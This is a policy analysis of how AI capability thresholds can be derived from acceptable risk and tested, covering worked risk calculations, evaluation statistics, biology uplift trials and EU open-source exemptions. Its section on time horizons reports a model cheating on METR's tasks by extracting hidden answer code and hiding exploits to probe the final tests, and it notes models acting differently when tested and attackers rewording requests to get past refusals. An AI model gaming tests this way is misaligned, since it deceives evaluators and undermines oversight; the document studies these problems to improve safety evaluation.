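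Even then, the company that designs the system has a lot of control over the system's label. If the refund agent sends a clerk 500 payments to approve in an eight-hour day, the clerk has less than a minute for each. The company could truthfully describe the clerk as an approver, although the clerk may just be clicking a button. A power like the one the DMV proposed for itself, to judge a vehicle by any relevant information, would let a regulator check how long the clerk spends on each payment and how often they refuse one.

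## How can a capability threshold be derived from a level of acceptable risk?

The Future of Life Institute's scheme would keep the risk from its tier 2 systems below a set level, but testers can't tell from a level of risk what to look for in a model. Company frameworks contain some detail on dangerous capabilities but little on how much harm the company would accept. To connect capabilities to a level of acceptable risk, somebody has to estimate how much harm a given capability would probably cause.

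### Risk, capability and indicator

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a model must not add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as tripling a novice's chance of making a known pathogen. An indicator is a measurable proxy for that capability, such as a score on a set of laboratory problems.

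Risk, capability and the indicator used to measure capability can change separately. If a new terrorist group forms, the risk from a model rises even though its capability hasn't changed. Training a model on the test questions raises the indicator but may not raise the capability.

Stelling and colleagues would pair each risk indicator with a control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. Once a model's score on the laboratory problems reaches a set value, the safeguards would have to block a set share of dangerous requests. The developer should also have a risk model that explains why these two values keep the remaining risk within its limit. They argue that a company without a stated limit still decides how much risk is acceptable, but does so implicitly when it picks its safeguards, and outsiders can't easily see when it becomes more lenient.

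### Why not decide releases by risk?

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. Risk thresholds are more principled because they concern harm directly, but they are harder to evaluate reliably. A developer can test how much its model helps a novice, but it can only estimate how many novices will try to make a weapon next year. If risk estimates become more reliable, Koessler and colleagues would give them a more direct role in decisions.

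Deriving the capability threshold in advance also makes it harder to manipulate. A company that re-estimated the risk before every launch could adjust its guesses about attackers until the estimate allowed it to launch on schedule. If it has already published the derivation, it can still adjust those guesses, but it has to change a public document.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, says in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that risk thresholds are much harder to set for AI than for older technologies because there is little historical data and AI may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

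Experts outside the companies share some of these doubts. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, the experts agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23) and that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). They supported using risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions (1.22) more strongly than using them to set capability thresholds (0.56). Their average rating was exactly 0 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment.

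Private-sector respondents were neutral on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while other respondents mildly favoured it (0.70).

### An illustrative derivation

The numbers in this example are invented, and real ones would be far less certain.

1. Choose a harm scenario. A small group with basic training in biology makes a known pathogen and releases it, killing 10,000 people.
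2. Estimate the baseline. Without the model, 5 groups try each year and each has a 0.1% chance of success, which gives a risk of 5 × 0.1% = 0.5% a year, or one attack in 200 years.
3. Estimate how much the model helps. Let *f* be the factor by which it multiplies a group's chance of success.
4. Subtract the effect of safeguards. Let *s* be the share of attempts to which they deny help. Those groups still have their original 0.1% chance.
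5. Find the value of *f* at which the risk reaches the limit.

If *B* is the baseline risk, the model adds

*B* × (1 − *s*) × (*f* − 1).

Setting this equal to the limit *L* gives the highest permitted factor:

*f* = 1 + *L* / (*B* × (1 − *s*)).

Suppose the model may add at most 0.1 percentage points a year. Without safeguards, the highest permitted factor is 1 + 0.1/0.5 = 1.2, so the model may raise a group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.12%. If safeguards deny help to 90% of attempts, the highest permitted factor rises to 1 + 0.1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 3.

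The second result depends entirely on the safeguards. If the developer publishes the model's parameters or someone steals them, whoever has them can remove the safeguards, and the limit goes back to 1.2. A new method of getting past the safeguards can also put a model over the limit after release. With *s* = 90%, a model that multiplies success by 2.5 adds 0.075 points, which is acceptable. If *s* falls to 50%, the same model adds 0.375 points, almost four times the acceptable increase.

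It's also easy to overestimate *s* by treating a model's refusal rate as the share of attempts denied help, because one attempt at an attack can involve many requests. Astra's refusal rate in OpenAI's tests was 91.5%, close to the 90% in the example. If an attacker words a request 10 different ways, and each try has an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.915^10, or 59%.

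### From a factor to a test

To test whether a model multiplies an attack's chance of success by 3, a developer has to split the attack into steps. Nobody can run real attacks, and a trial would need an enormous number of volunteers to reliably detect a change from 0.1% to 0.3%.

Suppose a biological attack takes five steps, such as obtaining materials and growing the pathogen, and a novice group has a 25% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.25^5, or about 0.1%. A model that raises the chance of completing one step from 25% to 75% triples the overall chance. Researchers could measure that help in a laboratory trial with harmless microbes. The capability threshold could therefore be the ability to raise novices' success rate on that step to 75%. The indicator might be the score on a written test above which earlier models gave that much help.

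But a model can also triple the overall chance by raising the chance of each of the five steps from 25% to 31%. A developer that tests one step at a time might not find any of these improvements worrying. Separate capability thresholds don't account for the combined effect of several modest capabilities, which is one reason to work from risk to capability.

The example also leaves out the risk that the model could add by encouraging more attempts. If the chatbot's existence persuades one more group a year to try, there are 6 attempts and the risk is 0.6%, even if the chatbot gives no useful help. That increase uses up the whole allowance, and no test of the model's capabilities would reveal it.

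### How far the answer moves

The number of attempts is probably the hardest input to estimate, because most people who plan such an attack don't tell anyone. The table shows the highest permitted factor for three guesses at this number, with the same 0.1% chance of success and limit of 0.1 points.

| Attempts a year | Baseline risk | No safeguards | Help denied to 90% | Help denied to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
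| 1 | 0.1% | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.2 | 3 | 21 |
| 25 | 2.5% | 1.04 | 1.4 | 5 |

If 90% of attempts are denied help, the threshold could be a model that makes groups 11 times as likely to succeed or one that makes them only 1.4 times as likely. The developer would have no data to choose between them.

The historical record is of little help. Thirty years without a successful attack of this kind would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 10% a year (3/30), which is 20 times the baseline in the example.

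### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

The derivation also needs a value for *L*, which evidence cannot supply because choosing it means deciding how much harm to accept. Regulators in other industries have made such decisions. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that, for people living near a nuclear plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. At the accident rates of the time, this limit was about 5 in 10 million a year.

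*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites FAA guidance from 1988 on failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. These should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of non-stop flight for one aircraft. The same rate is the strict end of the range for SIL 4, the top level for industrial safety functions.

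Neither limit transfers easily. Applied to all 340 million Americans, the nuclear goal would permit about 170 deaths a year. A 1.7% yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people gives the same expected number of deaths, and that chance is 17 times the limit in the example. A goal that protects each person from a local accident can therefore allow quite a high chance of a national disaster.

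Applying the aviation limit to AI requires a unit equivalent to the flight hour. If a developer used conversations as the unit, and its chatbot had a billion a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow one catastrophe a day.

The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed were only mildly in favour of adopting limits from other industries (0.61), relying on expert opinion (0.63) or using cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral on inferring a limit from the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving (−0.02).

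The nuclear industry may be more useful as an example of method. To check the 1986 goal directly, an operator would have to work out where the wind would carry the radiation and who lives there. US regulators therefore also use a simpler limit, under which serious core damage should occur no more than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. They chose this figure so that a plant that meets it should also meet the goal for deaths. Core damage has the same role here as a capability threshold does for Koessler and colleagues. However, AI developers have nothing comparable to the failure data for pumps and valves, or the physical models of what happens after a core melts, that nuclear engineers can use to link core damage to deaths.

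### Absolute or marginal risk

The limit in the example is marginal, meaning that it restricts the risk a model adds beyond the risk from what people can already do with other tools. An absolute limit would restrict the total risk. If society set an absolute limit of 0.4% a year, the world in the example would exceed it before anyone released a model, and a developer would have to withhold even a model that added no risk. A marginal limit avoids this by holding developers responsible only for the risk their models add.

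The main objection is that the baseline is unclear. Koessler and colleagues point out that if it includes competitors' models, one company's recklessness can make another company's model look harmless. In the example, suppose ten developers release models one after another, each slightly more helpful than the last. Each developer measures its model against a world that already contains the earlier ones. Each model adds only 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, so no developer breaks the limit, but together they triple the risk from 0.5% to 1.5%.

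Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could collectively weaken standards over time. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards after a competitor's release only if overall risk does not "meaningfully" increase, but even this condition could permit an increase of 0.1 points each time.

A baseline with a fixed date, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline, doesn't drift, but the comparison gets more artificial each year because testers can take away a volunteer's chatbot but not what the volunteer has already learned from it. A fixed date also disadvantages a late developer whose model is weaker than those everyone already uses. The model would fail the test, although withholding it would protect nobody.

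The choice matters little for loss of control, because without AI there is no risk that an AI system escapes human control, so all of the risk is added. The formula in the example can't be used here because it would divide by a baseline of zero. A developer would instead have to estimate the probability directly, from how often its model attempts something dangerous and how often people would fail to stop it.

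A marginal limit with a fixed date seems better for judging a single model, as long as someone also tracks the total risk. A company can't track the total alone because it doesn't know how much risk its competitors' models add.

### The Oxford convening

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss a standard set of risk tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which reports the results, defines each tier by expected harm, with safeguards specified in advance. It would sort systems by both the likelihood and the severity of the harm they might cause. In its example, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might both be unacceptable.

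They would base the tiers on numbers where a risk can be quantified. Where the estimates are too uncertain, they would use representative scenarios, with the full disaster as the top tier and partial versions as lower tiers. They would base tiers on capability alone only where neither method works. This reverses the order of current practice. It also goes further than Koessler and colleagues, who would still have companies base most decisions on capability.

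They consider cybersecurity the best area in which to start quantifying risk. Attacks are frequent and often reported, and AI will probably cause small incidents in poorly protected systems before it causes large ones in well-protected systems. Biological attacks are not preceded by smaller incidents in this way. The group also regards some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, as inherently hard to quantify.

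Because no measurement is exact, the memo recommends safety buffers that increase with the measurement error and the severity of the tier. In the laboratory example, a developer might set its threshold at 50% of novices completing the step, rather than the 75% at which the risk reaches the limit. Even this buffer may be too small, given how much the result changes with the number of attempts.

Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to choose safeguards. Under a risk budget, the company would estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk and what it costs, then choose any combination that brings total risk below the limit. This rewards companies for inventing cheaper safeguards, but it assumes that someone can measure how well they work. Alternatively, a regulator could require specific safeguards regardless of cost. The memo suggests that the second approach may be better while safeguards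 are poorly understood, especially for protecting the model's parameters from theft.

The group also wanted developers to classify a system repeatedly, from before training until after release. A new group of skilled attackers or a new way to bypass its safeguards could move an old model into a higher tier.

The group thinks a model's benefits should count too, but would base the tiers on harm alone until people can measure benefits better. It's hard to say how much one model contributes to curing a disease, or how to weigh that against deaths in an attack.

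The group also concluded that risk estimates should be more standardised so that governments could compare and combine them, because each company manages the risk from its own models while the public bears the risk from all of them. It also wanted governments to contribute information, since an intelligence agency knows more about terrorist groups than an AI company does.

A fairly small group of people works on these questions. Schuett co-wrote the 2024 paper, the survey and the memo, and three of the memo's other co-authors also worked on the most detailed attempt to put these ideas into practice. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

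### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

That attempt comes from SaferAI, the organisation that scored the company frameworks. The method Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 follows much the same path as the example, but with four factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

One method begins by listing types of attacker, target and attack. For cybersecurity, this produces about 560 combinations, from which researchers choose a small number that are realistic and cover the main ways AI might help attackers. They estimate the baseline from past incidents, and an expert checks the estimate.

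Next they link the factors to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks that they rank by difficulty. They ask experts to imagine a model that can reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty and fails at most harder ones. The experts then estimate, for instance, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a particular kind of malware. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, discusses the answers with the others, and guesses again. A computer then draws random values from these ranges thousands of times and calculates the harm each time, which gives a spread of results.

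Repeating the question for about five levels of difficulty produces a curve from benchmark score to risk. A developer could then find the score at which the curve reaches the acceptable level of risk. This score would be an indicator threshold derived from a risk threshold, which is what Koessler and colleagues asked for. This method would work only while the benchmark can still distinguish between models. Once models solve every task, their scores can no longer reflect any further increase in risk.

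*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI, and significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks used. No single factor explained the increase. AI raised both the number of attacks and their chance of success, so a threshold based only on how skilled a model makes an attacker would miss part of the risk.

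Nine human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine attacks. For the rest, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. On the attack that both groups assessed, the language models' probabilities were close to the humans'. But the models' estimates of how far AI would increase the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often much lower. Their estimates also expressed more certainty, particularly about very capable AI. Using language models costs little, but it could make the risk look smaller and better understood than the human experts think it is.

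The human experts disagreed most about the same quantities, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is a problem for setting thresholds because the estimates are least reliable for the powerful models that a high threshold is meant to cover.

The researchers seem undecided about how far to trust the method. In the methods paper, they write that their way of combining estimates lets them make overall claims with high confidence, but in the cyber report, they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this time. The evidence better supports the advice in the cyber report.

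For biological risk, Murray and colleagues cite Righetti and Halstead, who estimated how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The derivation needs an estimate like this to connect a laboratory trial to a risk limit. Wisakanto and colleagues, whom the methods paper also describes, use broad bands of likelihood that span orders of magnitude instead of exact probabilities. Such bands would suit loss of control, where the possible outcomes vary so much that Caputo and colleagues found even the severity difficult to estimate.

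### Does expert judgement do better?

Most companies have skipped this calculation and asked experts which capabilities seem too dangerous. That may be defensible. Murray and colleagues accept that breaking an attack into small steps can make an estimate worse, because the list of steps always misses some of the ways a real attacker might succeed. An expert who estimates the overall chance of success may allow for these without being able to name them. Experts who estimate separate steps may also each imagine a different attack, so their combined estimate may describe an attack none of them had in mind.

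However, an overall judgement leaves its assumptions unstated. Two experts may agree that a model would "significantly help" a novice even though one expects one attempt a year and the other expects 25. In the example, that difference moves the threshold from 11 to 1.4. Deriving the threshold would at least show them what they disagree about.

The derivation also depends on expert judgement, so it can't be more accurate than the estimates experts supply. Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers by secretly falsifying 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one person, checking baseline figures for attacks without AI, for which experts can draw on case studies. The test doesn't show that anyone can judge how much a future model will help attackers.

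To find out which approach is better, researchers would have to compare each approach's predictions with the harm that later occurred. They may be able to do this for cyberattacks within a few years, but for biological weapons the comparison would require attacks that everybody hopes will never happen.

In the meantime, developers could set the threshold both by expert judgment and by deriving it from acceptable risk, then compare the results. If the company's experts would accept a model that makes novices ten times as likely to succeed, but the derivation gives a limit of three times, the company should have to explain which input it thinks is wrong. If nobody can settle the question, the lower threshold is safer, at least if crossing it leads first to more testing and stronger safeguards rather than to a ban.

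## How can an evaluation show which side of a threshold a model is on?

A developer that has derived a capability threshold must still determine whether its model has crossed it. Suppose the threshold is the ability to help 75% of novices complete a difficult laboratory step, and the model scores 60% on a written test about that step. The developer can't classify the model from this score alone, because the written test may be a poor guide to laboratory work, the evaluators may have prompted the model badly, and a second run might give 66%.

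Evaluators rarely test the dangerous activity itself, so they use proxy tasks, such as growing a harmless virus instead of a pathogen. Choosing a proxy is hard when the threshold is abstract. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a model that "meaningfully" helps an amateur build a bioweapon. Evaluators can't test for that until someone specifies how much help is meaningful and which weapons count.

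### Cheap tests first

Thorough evaluations are slow and expensive, so developers usually start with cheap automated tests and go further only if a model reaches a warning level. The EU's Code of Practice, as quoted by METR, allows "lighter-touch" evaluations at set points during a model's life but requires a full assessment before it goes on the market. Microsoft runs its screening tests during and after pre-training, before deployment, and at least every six months after that. The start-up Magic chose a single trigger. If its model solves more than half of a public set of programming problems, the company must adopt a full programme of dangerous-capability tests.

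A dangerous model that the screening misses may never get a full evaluation, as with a compute filter. If screening catches 90% of dangerous models and the full evaluation catches 90% of those, the two together catch only 81%. The warning level should therefore be well below the threshold.

The Emirati company G42 presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that is definitely below that threshold. This screen saves a smaller developer a lot of work, but it could miss a model with a dangerous skill that the benchmarks don't cover.

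### Elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability during an evaluation. If a model refuses to answer a question about viruses, evaluators learn about its safeguards but not whether it could answer. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best scaffolding available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly advises giving testers a version they don't have to jailbreak, and letting them add tools or fine-tune it. Fine-tuning matters most when the developer plans to publish the model's parameters, since anyone could then fine-tune it.

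Evaluators can't know that they have found everything a model can do. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may get out of the model later. A lower bound can only show that a model is above a threshold. To conclude that it is below, the developer also has to judge that attackers won't do much better than its own testers did.

Ordinary users working with a model often score lower than the model does on its own. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, leading experts averaged 22% and novices helped by language models averaged 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. If a threshold concerns what novices can do with a model, the 28% is the more relevant figure today, but a better interface or more practice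 by users could raise it without any change to the model.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

### What 20 failures can prove

Suppose a rule puts a model in the upper tier if it succeeds at a certain attack in at least 10% of attempts. The evaluators run the test 20 times and the model fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 14%, the chance of 20 straight failures is still about 5%, so the evaluators can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 14%, but not that it is below 10%. For that, they would need 29 straight failures, since 0.9^29 is about 4.7%.

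| Rate to rule out | Runs needed with no successes | Runs needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The test is also hard to pass for models that should pass it. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in 29 attempts, and its developer would then have to run more tests or accept the upper tier.

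The calculation covers only the task that the evaluators repeated. Twenty-nine failures against one well-defended server say little about the next server.

### Safety margins

A model can also cross a threshold between evaluations, as its developer trains it further or users find better ways to prompt it. Developers therefore set a warning level below the threshold. Google DeepMind calls its warning levels "alert thresholds" and means them to flag a model that might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next assessment. Stelling and colleagues object that the company doesn't define the size of the gap between the two levels.

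The size can be worked out, at least roughly. Let *T* be the threshold, *i* the interval between evaluations, *d* the time in which the capability doubles, and *m* the factor by which a test may understate it. The warning level is then

*T* / (*m* × 2^(*i*/*d*)).

If the threshold is the ability to solve eight-hour hacking challenges, the length of challenge models can solve doubles every four months, and the developer tests every six months, the warning level is 8 / 2^1.5, or about 2.8 hours. If the true figure might be twice the measured one, the warning level drops to 1.4 hours. Testing every three months would raise it to 2.4 hours with the same margin, so a developer that tests more often can wait longer before it has to act.

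In practice, companies have used simpler rules. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute on risk-relevant tests, or after six months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation. The November 2025 version of METR's example framework includes light tests at every doubling of effective compute and, with a few exceptions, a full assessment at least every six months for the most capable models on the market. Fixed intervals are easy to follow, but they require a larger margin if progress speeds up.

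### Three time horizons for one model

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To calculate it, METR gives models more than 100 programming tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. A number of hours seems like an ideal threshold for a rule, and METR's example framework uses eight hours for both hacking and AI research.

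In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check. The measured time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

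| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

If the threshold were 24 hours, METR's usual method would put Sol in the lower tier, and either of the other two methods would put it in the upper tier. If the threshold were eight hours, all three estimates would put Sol in the upper tier. But the interval for the usual method starts at five hours, so Sol's developer could still argue that nobody had proved Sol was above the threshold.

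A rule written in hours would therefore need to define cheating and specify how to score it. The right scoring probably depends on the danger. A model that copies a hidden answer hasn't shown that it can write the program, so counting the attempt as a failure makes sense for a threshold about AI research. For a threshold about hacking, breaking into the test environment may be the skill the evaluators are looking for. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so two laboratories could get different results from the same model.

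The rule would also have to name a success rate. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

METR regarded none of Sol's three figures as robust. It still concluded that the model didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. That judgement seems reasonable, but a rule that set only a threshold in hours would not have allowed it.

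Some critics doubt that time horizons are a good guide to real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR can score all its tasks automatically and that none involves working with others. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks models can manage inside those companies are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. If these critics are right, a threshold set in benchmark hours would put models in the upper tier too early.

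Even measuring real work leaves uncertainty. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks that year studying Anthropic's internal data and reported in November that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI to double the rate of progress, so the range includes values on both sides. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times, just short of double. A METR researcher quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* still thought the threshold already looked crossed.

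### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The largest public test of whether language models help novices in a real biology laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

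Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no instruction in laboratory methods. The three tasks in the core sequence were growing human cells, assembling two pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants had to find out how to do each task and pick the right materials from a list that also contained useless ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

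Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The first rate was 0.79 times the second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with any effect from cutting novices' chances to about a quarter to multiplying them by 2.6.

In the invented derivation from acceptable risk, a model was allowed to multiply a group's chance of success by at most 1.2 without safeguards, or by 3 if safeguards denied help to 90% of attempts. Taken at face value, the trial just about rules out a factor of 3 for mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out 1.2. Researchers would need about 4,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase that small from a base of 6.6%.

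The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed also expected far more people to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

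The language models may have helped modestly. The group with access to them did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. However, Hong and colleagues designed this analysis after seeing the low completion rates.

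In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tests as those with only the internet. A developer using that figure as its indicator would put the models above a limit of 3, while one using the laboratory trial would put them below it.

The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. But a determined attacker might have longer than eight weeks and use the models better. Two in five participants with language models never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

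The headline result is even weaker evidence about later models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations to find where they had failed at assembling DNA. Of the 60 people with language models who had requested materials, only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at the same 41% rate, 25 would have finished this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably optimistic, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, but it shows how much the result could change without any improvement in participants' laboratory skills.

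The trial's most durable result may be its baseline, the success rate of novices using the internet alone. Experts had disagreed widely beforehand about what these novices could do. If a new trial with better models found an increase of 15 percentage points, researchers would now know that the novices' success rate had more than tripled.

### When tests can't exclude a level

For several years, developers could cite poor benchmark results as evidence that their models were below a threshold. A model that knew less virology than a virologist probably couldn't teach virology to a novice. By early 2025 this argument no longer worked. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026). A high score doesn't prove that a model can guide a novice through laboratory work, but the developer can no longer cite poor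 results as evidence that it can't.

The same thing happens with time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for its time horizon. Harder tasks would narrow the interval, but the problem would return when the next model solved those too.

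Developers have responded by classifying models as a precaution. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI later did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra.

A laboratory trial could in principle settle such a case, but it takes too long. Companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, and the three companies whose models were covered by the eight-week trial released two new ones while it was running. The METR post proposes running trials about every six months to check whether developers are still interpreting the quicker benchmarks correctly. The first trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for a large AI company.

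Developers would also need to have safeguards ready before a trial showed that they were necessary. They could then tighten the safeguards within days of a bad result if the model runs on their own servers. They couldn't do this for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because they can't take back the copies.

### Who should have to prove it?

In the example of 20 runs and a 10% threshold, five or more successes would show with 95% confidence that the model is above the threshold. Zero to four successes would be inconclusive, because even zero would not show with the same confidence that the model is below it. An inconclusive result puts the model in the lower tier if the regulator has to prove that it is above the threshold, and in the upper tier if the developer has to prove that it is below.

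For biological weapons, METR's example framework presumes that a model is in the dangerous tier if it performs about as well on biology benchmarks as models that other companies have already placed there as a precaution. It is then up to the developer to rebut this with later evidence, such as a laboratory trial. The 2025 trial would be a weak rebuttal, even for the models it tested, because it does not rule out a 2.6-fold increase. The companies also had newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published it.

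As with the EU's compute threshold, the developer is better placed to provide the evidence. It has the version of the model without refusals and the money for more runs, while a regulator has to ask for both. METR could publish its findings on Sol only after OpenAI had reviewed and approved the text, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. If regulators had to prove that a model was dangerous, a developer could stay in the lower tier by testing very little. Requiring the developer to prove that the model isn't dangerous gives it a reason to pay for the other nine runs.

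But some developers will be unable to show that their models belong in the lower tier, even if the models are harmless. No number of runs can show that elicitation is complete, and once models saturate a benchmark, a better test may not exist yet. A company could end up in the upper tier because evaluation methods are too limited, rather than because of anything its model can do.

That is acceptable if the upper tier only means more monitoring and stronger safeguards, but a ban, or an order to stop training, should require positive evidence that the model is over the threshold. The exception is publishing a model's parameters. Because nobody can reverse that release if better evidence appears later, the developer should first have to show that the model is below the threshold.

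## Which exceptions exist, and how do companies design around definitions?

The EU AI Act imposes fewer requirements on developers of lower-tier general-purpose models if they publish the models' parameters, even though publication cannot be reversed. This exception depends on what counts as "free and open-source". Other exceptions depend on what counts as research, a similar model or a new model. Each gives companies a reason to fit their products to the wording.

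### Open-source models

A provider that qualifies for the open-source exception does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. The Act grants the exception on the grounds that an open model is already transparent. The provider must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content because, as the European Commission points out, an open release may reveal little about the training data.

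To qualify, the provider must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and how to use it. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Research-only licences do not qualify, and neither do licences that require very large companies to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences do for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The provider may require credit, check users' identities for security, and forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety.

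The model must also be free, and the Commission interprets payment broadly. A provider loses the exception if it charges commercial users, makes people buy support to get access, or offers the model only on its own website with paid advertising. Requiring users to provide personal data also counts as payment, unless the provider uses the data strictly for security. However, a provider may sell an optional premium version with advanced features and keep the exception, so it can use the free model to advertise the premium one.

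The exception ends when a model enters the upper tier, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ. This seems right, because publishing parameters can replace some documents but not a safety test. The 10^25 FLOP threshold therefore matters more for open developers than for closed ones, because an open developer that crosses it takes on both the upper-tier duties and the paperwork it had previously avoided.

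Openness still affects security duties in the upper tier. The Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to protect a model from theft only until they publish its parameters or securely delete them. It also exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one downloadable model. Thieves have little reason to steal a model that is worse than one they can download for free. But the exemption doesn't specify which capabilities to compare, and a model could be worse than a downloadable one at most tasks but better at hacking.

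### Research and unreleased models

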